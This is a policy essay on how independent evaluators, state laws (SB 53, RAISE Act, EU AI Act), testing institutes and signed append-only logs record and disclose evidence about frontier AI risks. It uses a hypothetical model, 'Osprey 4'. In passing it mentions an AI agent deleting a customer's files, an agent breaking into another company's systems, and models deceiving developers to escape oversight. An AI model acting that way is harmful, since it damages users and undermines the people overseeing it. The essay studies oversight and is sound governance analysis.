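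SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got around its protections. It discloses which versions it received and how long it had them. If it thinks the access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

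SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for redaction, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio withholds biological details that could help someone cause harm, and it tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections.

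Under these rules, Calder could ask Fenwick to remove the description of its unannounced safeguard, but not the 50% success rate. Other cases would be harder to decide. A person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, competitors and people worried about AI automating AI research would both like to know how well an unreleased model writes software.

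SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model shows that disclosure under the AEF-1 standard can help readers judge a result but can't secure the evaluator more time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the model's release. SecureBio received four business days, or six calendar days, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Because SecureBio disclosed all three figures, readers know that it had a fifth of that time and can treat a reassuring result with caution.

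Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. An evaluator without adequate evidence can decline to give a verdict and publish that decision. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public list of the models it has examined, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Without that entry, a reader might assume that Apollo had never looked at the model.

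The AI Evaluator Forum asked for much more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period. More than 100 people had signed it when it appeared on 18 September, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The first of its five conditions is that evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no significant other business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should also embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

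Evaluators should also be able to publish their findings, their evidence and the terms they worked under. A company could ask for redactions to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, but only through a process with a time limit. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. They need protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering. They also need the same level of access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with staff.

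The time limit matters because a company can make a report much less useful by delaying it. If Fenwick finished its work in April and Calder spent six months discussing redactions, customers would have been using Osprey 4 since May without the report, even though Calder had never refused permission.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI accepted

In September 2026, before the letter appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", and his company endorsed "editorial independence". But two people with knowledge of the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish.

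The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed measures such as having employees watch the evaluators at work and forbidding evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, as usual, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

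Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, according to one person familiar with the talks, and a week later the company announced that METR had started work with employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will show evaluators the private material and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It says it aims to narrow the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself.

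Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they can challenge these in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. Six METR employees have this access, with Anthropic hardware and office space.

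Two of the three tiers therefore allow publication without permission, but Anthropic decides who gets into them. It placed SecureBio in the lowest tier, to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report, and said it would consider wider access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio's own rules don't let developers remove unfavourable findings. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's right to approve the whole report, unless Anthropic agrees not to withhold approval because findings are unfavourable. There is a reasonable case for a trial period with an unfamiliar evaluator, since a leaked secret can't be recovered, but the trial also gives the evaluator a reason to please the company.

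OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on the evaluation. Each organisation has different terms. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests but can't publish results about models used only inside the company, according to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader.

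Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months and has published the most detailed terms. Under one unusual term, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI can be compared with what the open letter asks for:

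| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of findings and evidence | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Openness about limits | METR can publicly question redactions without revealing what they hide | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list questions it couldn't assess |
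| Access like that of privileged staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Private conversations with staff | METR asked developers to allow private interviews | Apollo can speak to approved staff and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |

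METR's terms come close to the letter's conditions. The main difference concerns the model's architecture, since the letter exempts only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Apollo's release rights are also fairly strong, so critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said talking to employees helps evaluators notice what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

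Evaluators need both the right to publish and access to the evidence. Calder could let Fenwick publish its full report and still keep an embarrassing incident secret by withholding the file. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if the assessors can publish freely, they are unlikely to say much about the company's compliance if they haven't been allowed to investigate it.

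### Researchers without a contract

Evaluators can avoid these negotiations by waiting until a model is public. METR lists 15 evaluation projects from March 2023 to September 2026, three of which had no company involvement. All three tested models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that release model weights. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw access. That person can test the model in private, publish the results and keep a copy of the weights so that others can check the results later.

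A researcher testing a model that runs only on the company's servers has to accept the company's terms of service, often without a chance to negotiate. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), since archived, prohibited customers from trying to discover the "underlying components" of its services and from extracting a model through attacks. They also required customers to follow OpenAI's usage policies and its policy on sharing and publication. Such rules can help stop thieves and criminals, but a researcher checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack may send it the same requests as someone planning one. The company might close the researcher's account, and the researcher might worry about a lawsuit.

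In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a legal and technical safe harbour for independent evaluators. Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The technical part protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Both protect people who test someone else's model, whereas the safe harbours in the deterrence argument protect companies that report their own risks.

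The legal promise should do little to help criminals who pose as researchers, because it applies only to people who follow the reporting rules and wouldn't oblige a company to turn off a model's safeguards. Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder, because the company has to tell researchers from attackers as requests come in. If the company alone decides, it could suspend a critic and blame a policy violation. The proposal would therefore have independent organisations help vouch for researchers and would let researchers appeal against suspensions.

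Even a generous safe harbour would leave large gaps in the record. Researchers without a contract usually can't test a closed model before release, see its full reasoning or find out how the company uses it internally. But they can keep testing long after launch, and there can be many more of them than a company would invite. They are also the only people who don't need the company's permission to check an embedded evaluator's findings about a public model.

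### Audits and assurance levels

"Independent evaluation" and "audit" can mean anything from a few days with a chatbot to months inside a company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such different efforts. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims and used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute in January 2026. The levels come from its founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, which had 47 co-authors, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) recounts.

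At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, as outside evaluators often do now. At the highest level, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which would make it strong enough to support an international treaty. Auditors at higher levels see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

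Fenwick's test of Osprey 4 would rank near the bottom of the assurance levels. Fenwick recorded the identifier of the checkpoint it received, but it had to take Calder's word that this was the model due for release. To rule out a substitution, it would need to inspect Calder's systems or monitor the model from testing to launch. An insurer that knew the assurance level could account for this uncertainty when setting a premium, without reading the contract between Calder and Fenwick.

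Cotra's objection applies here because an auditor can have excellent access and still lack an agreed standard to apply. She would rather see evaluators produce new evidence than certify claims that are too vague to test. The objection is weaker for simple factual claims. An auditor can check whether Calder ran the tests it listed, whether it deployed the model it tested and whether it left incidents out of its report. These checks don't require a settled science of AI risk, and they would help make the record more complete. Cotra wants the evidence made public for questions such as whether Osprey 4 is safe enough to release.

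Both approaches need the company to give the evaluator access. Independent evaluation was one of four measures in the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord, which President Trump has called "morally binding", doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate their terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

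## The case for governments holding the records

Governments can demand evidence that a developer would refuse to give an evaluator. If an evaluator insists on publishing everything it finds, the developer can hire another one. The developer can't avoid New York's AI law as easily, because the law covers any sufficiently large model that operates in the state, wherever its developer is based. Supporters of public control would therefore have a regulator or a government testing institute hold the records and decide what to release.

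A government also has experience keeping secrets. It can test a model in a classified facility, and a developer may show it details that would be dangerous to publish. It can compare companies, too. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four developers in its pilot, but a regulator that receives the same forms from every developer could ask why one reports so few incidents. A public archive can outlast a company, so if Calder went bankrupt or sold Osprey 4, an insurer could still ask the state for the model's history.

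The American laws passed so far are more modest and follow an approach known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to California's law, describes this approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The guide presents such laws partly as a way to gather evidence. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait, and better information helps them decide what to do next. How well this works depends on how much of the record the government receives.

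### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Suppose Calder is that large. When it releases Osprey 4, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in the system card. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Calder must also assess the risks of using its models internally, and send a confidential summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

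Calder has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Calder must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

Very few people will read these reports. Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. It or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Both kinds of document are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. A customer choosing between Osprey 4 and a competitor's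 model won't be able to tell from that report which company had the incidents.

SB 53 also gives the state some evidence that the developer did not choose to send. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report concerns about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it. If Calder hid a serious test result, a report from its staff might be the only way for the state to learn of it.

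New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. That text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies many of California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has happened or have good reason to believe so. Calder needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

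A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. It has already opened a registration portal, and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers must tell the office who owns them and whom to contact, and file again if a model's ownership changes. The state would therefore know who had bought Osprey 4, but the filing contains no test results.

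### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the regulator more power. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls. Models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice or by other means.

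artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out what signatories promise. If a model poses "systemic" risks, meaning risks on the scale of a whole society, its developer must submit a detailed report before release. The report covers how the developer identified and reduced the risks, how the model behaves and what outside evaluators found. The Commission's AI Office also receives the developer's safety framework without redactions, within five business days of its completion. Deadlines for incident reports depend on severity, with two days for an incident that affects critical infrastructure.

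The public has a weaker claim to these records. Developers should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, but models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. The AI Office would therefore see far more of Osprey 4's record than Cal OES would, though only Californians could count on a public summary of the results.

The Code also helps researchers publish without going through the regulator. Signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those who test in good faith and handle the results responsibly. Evaluators should be able to publish within 30 business days unless a heightened systemic risk justifies a longer delay. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and others proposed, with a time limit added.

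The three regimes compare as follows. The Next Web reported the EU's maximum fine in August 2026.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What the government receives | Unredacted framework, report on each model with systemic risk, incident reports | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus ownership details |
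| Who may read it | The AI Office | Staff who need to know; other public bodies for incident reports | Authorised staff; other public bodies at the office's discretion |
| What developers publish | Summaries when needed to reduce risk | Framework and a report with each new model | The same |
| What the government reports | Not set by the Code | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | Anonymised annual report from 2028 |
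| How long developers keep records | Ten years for model records, five for incident reports | Five years for text removed from public documents | The same |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### What stays with the developer

California and New York will hold very little of Osprey 4's record. The 300 transcripts stay with Fenwick, and the checkpoint stays with Calder. Each developer writes its own summary and sets its own danger thresholds, so two companies could both report that a model fell below the threshold after using different tests and thresholds. Officials would find it hard to compare the reports without asking for the underlying evidence.

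The retention rules could also do more to preserve records after a company fails. The developer keeps the ten-year and five-year files, and its duty to keep them does little to protect them once it has gone bankrupt. If Calder collapsed in 2028, the government would still have the reports it had already received, but the transcripts might be lost. A law could fix this by requiring developers to deposit with the state a sealed copy that officials would open only in defined circumstances.

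Many incidents will never reach the state. Under both American laws, a critical safety incident must involve (1) death or injury from a loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights, (2) harm from a catastrophic risk, or (3) a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. None of these happened when the customer's Osprey 4 agent deleted files in June. Even a break-in to another company's computers by an agent might not qualify if it injured nobody and did limited damage. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

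Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could discourage selective disclosure. If Calder published one reassuring test result and left out nine alarming ones, a court might well consider its report misleading. But the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and the Attorney General would first have to find out about the nine missing results.

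The fines may also be too small. In the earlier example, publishing a serious flaw cost Calder $3 million in lost sales. If California and New York each imposed the maximum for a single first violation, hiding the flaw would cost $2 million, and only if somebody discovered it. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is much harder to treat as a business expense. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, it would be €600 million.

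On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving companies to set their own. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would also undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would have to report more kinds of incident. Common standards would make the results easier to compare, but the Legislature has not yet made these proposals law.

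### Government testing institutes

A government can also produce records by testing models itself. The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release under voluntary agreements. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers often supply copies of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from several agencies can take part in the testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen.

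CAISI's agreements give officials access to the evidence but don't guarantee that anyone else will see it. CAISI has published some detailed reports, including an unfavourable one on DeepSeek's models in September 2025. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without the company's cooperation. A government may also find it easier to criticise a foreign company than a domestic one whose next model it hopes to test.

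In May 2024 the British institute reported on five models identified only by colours, so readers learned about the technology but got no help choosing a product. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Other findings reach the public through developers' system cards, and the developer decides how much to include. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from British testers, so the institute had no pre-release evidence on it to publish.

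New York is trying to combine testing with legal powers. It has set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the RAISE Act office review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. If Calder sends the office a vague summary, the office will at least have experts who can identify what is missing.

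### The White House accord and Congress

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump published, leaves the records with the companies. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's terms at length. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. Independent members of the company's board receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes any problems. The terms don't require the company to publish these reports or give the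 government a copy, so a bad audit of Calder could go no further than its board. The signatories do accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The administration has also been slow to publish its own rules. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the framework, outsiders couldn't judge whether a model had passed a demanding test or an easy one.

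Congress could give federal testing a firmer basis. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that some lawmakers have introduced draft bills to make CAISI permanent, but none had passed by May 2026. Making the centre permanent in its present form would keep federal test results in the Commerce Department. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part. The Energy Department would then hold evidence that CAISI now gets only by agreement.

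### Licensed private verifiers

Some supporters of regulation doubt that a government can hire enough experts to test every important model. They want it to approve private organisations to do the testing, much as states license accountants to audit companies. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted this idea, and a California bill made a weaker version law in September 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* lists Fathom as the bill's source.

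The original bill would have given the state and the verifiers a lot of power. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private verifiers for three-year terms, based on their plans for keeping risks acceptable. The verifiers would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise.

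This presumption would have given developers a strong reason to pay for verification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. The state would have had to catch verifiers that lowered their standards to win customers, which requires some of the expertise the scheme was supposed to supply.

Legislators removed both the certificates and the presumption. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and must have procedures for suspending those that mislead it or keep poor records. Companies may pay the verifiers that assess them, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire a verifier. If someone later sues over harm caused by a model,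 an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying that industry can't "simply grade its own homework".

Under the final SB 813, the public learns more about verifiers than about AI systems. Each approved organisation must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its standards, methods, governance and funding, but doesn't have to include its findings about any model. If Fenwick became an approved verifier, a relying party could learn who paid it and how it worked, but Calder's contract could still determine whether anyone saw the score.

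Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their own safety frameworks. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the full audit goes to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, while the public gets a redacted summary. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. Penalties can reach $3 million per violation.

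OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Like Cotra's objection to auditing, TechNet's is weaker for factual questions, such as whether Calder ran the tests it had promised. A promise to take "appropriate" precautions would be much harder to audit, and the law gives companies some incentive to write such promises.

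### The study that NIST did not release

A government that can compel disclosure can also suppress the results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran this red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company, to see how well the systems resisted misuse. The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The organisers completed a report, but it was never published.

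According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was not published to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had also been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

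The motives for not publishing the report are less well documented than the fact that it wasn't published. The evidence comes from anonymous sources who don't all give the same explanation. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity and inclusion, while another theory is that the government wanted to focus on weapons of mass destruction. The results may also have been awkward for NIST, because participants reportedly found some categories in its risk framework too vague to be useful. Whatever the reason, company representatives attended the exercise and could learn about their products' flaws, while their customers had no report to read. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of testing.

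Political pressure can also affect who runs the testing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. After seeing this, a later director might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the White House or helps a company it dislikes.

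### Limiting political control

One remedy is a publication deadline that officials can't postpone. If the law had given NIST 60 days from the end of the exercise, the report would have been due by the end of December 2024, before the change of administration. The deadline should run from the last day of testing, since an agency could otherwise delay publication by leaving the report unfinished. If a finding is too dangerous to publish in full, the law could still require the agency to release the name of the system, the date and purpose of the test, and the overall result.

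Laws in California and New York already set dates for annual reports, but the dates apply only to anonymised totals. Both laws require officials to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These exceptions are reasonable, but an official under pressure could stretch them. Doing so would be riskier if people could challenge a redaction before a judge, who could read the hidden text in private.

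Statutory independence would protect the people who make these decisions. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so an administration can rename it or change its priorities without asking Congress, as happened in 2025 when the AI Safety Institute became CAISI. A law could give its director a fixed term, allow dismissal only for misconduct and let the centre publish without approval from the Commerce Department. Funding can protect an office too. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, which will make it less dependent on the annual budget. Developers that dislike its findings will still have to pay, whereas they could stop paying an evaluator they had hired.

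Giving copies to several public bodies would make the records even harder to suppress. In Illinois, the audit goes to both an agency under the governor and a separately elected Attorney General, so one official can't suppress it alone. The same company may also have to report an incident to California, New York and the EU. But more copies mean more chances for a leak, and they don't help the public if every office that holds one must keep it secret.

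## The case for portable records that others can check

A relying party that gets a record from a developer, an evaluator or a government has to trust that organisation to keep the record intact and hand it over. Supporters of portable records want to remove this dependence by letting the record travel with the AI system or its owner. If Fenwick signed its report on Osprey 4, an insurer with Fenwick's public key could verify the signature years later, even if Calder had gone bankrupt and Fenwick had stopped responding.

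Much of the interest in portable records comes from people building markets for AI agents, where agents from different companies may hire and pay each other without having dealt with each other before. *ATEP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a format for these agents' records. Each marketplace now runs its own reputation system, so an agent with 1,000 successful sessions on one platform starts from zero on the next. This benefits the platforms, because owners can't leave without giving up their agents' reputations.

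A record can be genuine but still false or incomplete. Most difficulties with portable records concern who may write entries and whether the subject can leave some out.

### Credit files and signed credentials

The consumer credit file is a well-known example of a record that follows its subject from one company to another. Lenders report borrowers' payments to a credit bureau, and another lender can buy the file when a borrower applies for a loan. Borrowers can't choose what goes into it. In the United States they can see their files and dispute errors, and a bureau must usually investigate a dispute within 30 days. It must also drop most negative information after seven years.

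A bureau for AI systems would work much the same way. Customers, evaluators and insurers would report what happened when they used or tested Osprey 4. Calder could see the customer's report about the deleted files and dispute it, but couldn't remove it just because it was bad for business.

Everyone would still have to trust the bureau as the single holder of the records, and it could make mistakes or lose data to hackers. It would also need a steady supply of reports. American lenders generally report to credit bureaus by choice, partly because they want to see each other's files. Calder's customers might have less to gain from reporting, and some contracts might forbid it.

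The alternative is a signed credential that the subject carries, much as a graduate carries a diploma, so no central organisation has to keep the records. But the subject decides which credentials to show, and Calder has no reason to show one that describes deleted files. Credentials therefore suit evidence that the subject wants others to see. A bureau can also collect evidence that the subject would rather hide.

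### How a credential is issued and checked

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a standard format called Verifiable Credentials. Its three main roles are the issuer, the holder and the verifier. If Fenwick issued a credential for its test of Osprey 4, Calder would hold it and an insurer could verify it as follows:

1. Fenwick generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website.
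2. Fenwick writes its claim in the standard format, with its own name, the hash of the checkpoint, a description of the test, the 50% success rate and the date.
3. Fenwick's software puts the fields in a fixed order, so that the same content always produces the same file, and signs the file with the private key.
4. Fenwick sends the credential to Calder, which stores it and can show it to anyone.
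5. The insurer gets the public key from Fenwick's website and uses it to check the signature. If Calder had changed 50% to 30%, the check would fail.
6. The insurer checks that Fenwick hasn't withdrawn the credential and that the hash matches the model it has been asked to insure.

The insurer must get the public key from somewhere other than the credential. Otherwise a forger could create a new key pair, sign a false report and include the public key in the file. The signature would be valid but prove only that the file was internally consistent. This mistake is easy to make. The IETF draft *The Agent Record* (2026), another proposed format for agents' histories, reports that two outside reviewers each found a different place where its checking software trusted a key that came with the record.

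If records can be withdrawn, the verifier depends on the issuer again. If Fenwick discovered that its scorer was broken, it would need to publish a notice, and the insurer would have to look for it. Verifiers depend on the issuer even more for running totals, because an agent's owner could keep showing an old record from before a run of failures. Stone suggests that verifiers check whether the issuing platform has updated the record within the past 24 hours. A platform that closed or refused to reissue a record could then make it worthless within a day. A credential for one completed test is less vulnerable because the result doesn't need daily updates.

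### Logs that reveal changes

A credential doesn't show when Fenwick wrote it or whether Fenwick gave other people a different version. An append-only log can help with both problems. It is a public list that people can add entries to, designed so that anyone can detect a change to an old entry. Web browsers already use such logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to catch wrongly issued security certificates for websites.

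The log is built as a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose a registry has eight entries. It computes a hash of each one, h1 to h8, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

- h12 comes from h1 and h2, h34 from h3 and h4, h56 from h5 and h6, and h78 from h7 and h8.
- h1234 comes from h12 and h34, and h5678 from h56 and h78.
- The root comes from h1234 and h5678.

The registry signs and publishes the root, which is a single short code that depends on all eight entries.

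Suppose Fenwick's report is entry 3. To prove that the log includes it, the registry gives the insurer the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The insurer computes h3 from its own copy of the report, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the log contains exactly that report. If someone had altered a single digit, h3 would be different, and so would every hash above it. The insurer learns nothing about the contents of the other seven entries.

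The proof stays short as the log grows because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A log with about a million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes.

The same tree can show that the registry hasn't altered earlier entries. When the log had only four entries, its root was h1234. Someone who kept that root can combine it with h5678 to get the current root, which confirms that the first four entries haven't changed.

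A dishonest registry could still show one log to the insurer and another to Calder. *The Agent Record* uses witnesses to guard against this. The registry signs a new root every five minutes. Each witness checks that the latest root extends the last one it saw, signs it and publishes the signature where the registry can't edit it. If the insurer and Calder have different roots, they can show that the registry misled one of them. The witnesses need to be independent of the registry and each other, so the scheme still requires some trust, but one honest witness can expose a rewrite.

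Most relying parties will leave these calculations to software, so they also depend on whoever writes it. A review of the draft's checking program found that it handled large numbers wrongly, so it would accept forged proofs for logs with more than about 4.3 billion entries. The maintainers fixed the error and added a warning for other programmers.

### What a log can't prove

A log can't prove that everyone entered every event. If Calder never submits its June report about the deleted files, the log will have no gap where the report should be. The signatures and proofs for the other entries will still be valid, and the witnesses will have no reason to object.

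*The Agent Record* proposes that the registry give the sender a signed receipt for each entry it accepts. If the entry never appears, the sender can publish the receipt as evidence that the registry left it out. This is only a partial remedy, because someone must have submitted the event and received a receipt. Calder could avoid creating that evidence by not reporting the event. Registering tests before running them would expose some missing results, but nobody can register an accident in advance.

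A log also can't show that an entry was true when its author wrote it, but it does make backdating difficult. If Calder invented two years of flawless service in one afternoon, the witnesses' timestamps would show when it added the entries.

### Proving a score with secure hardware

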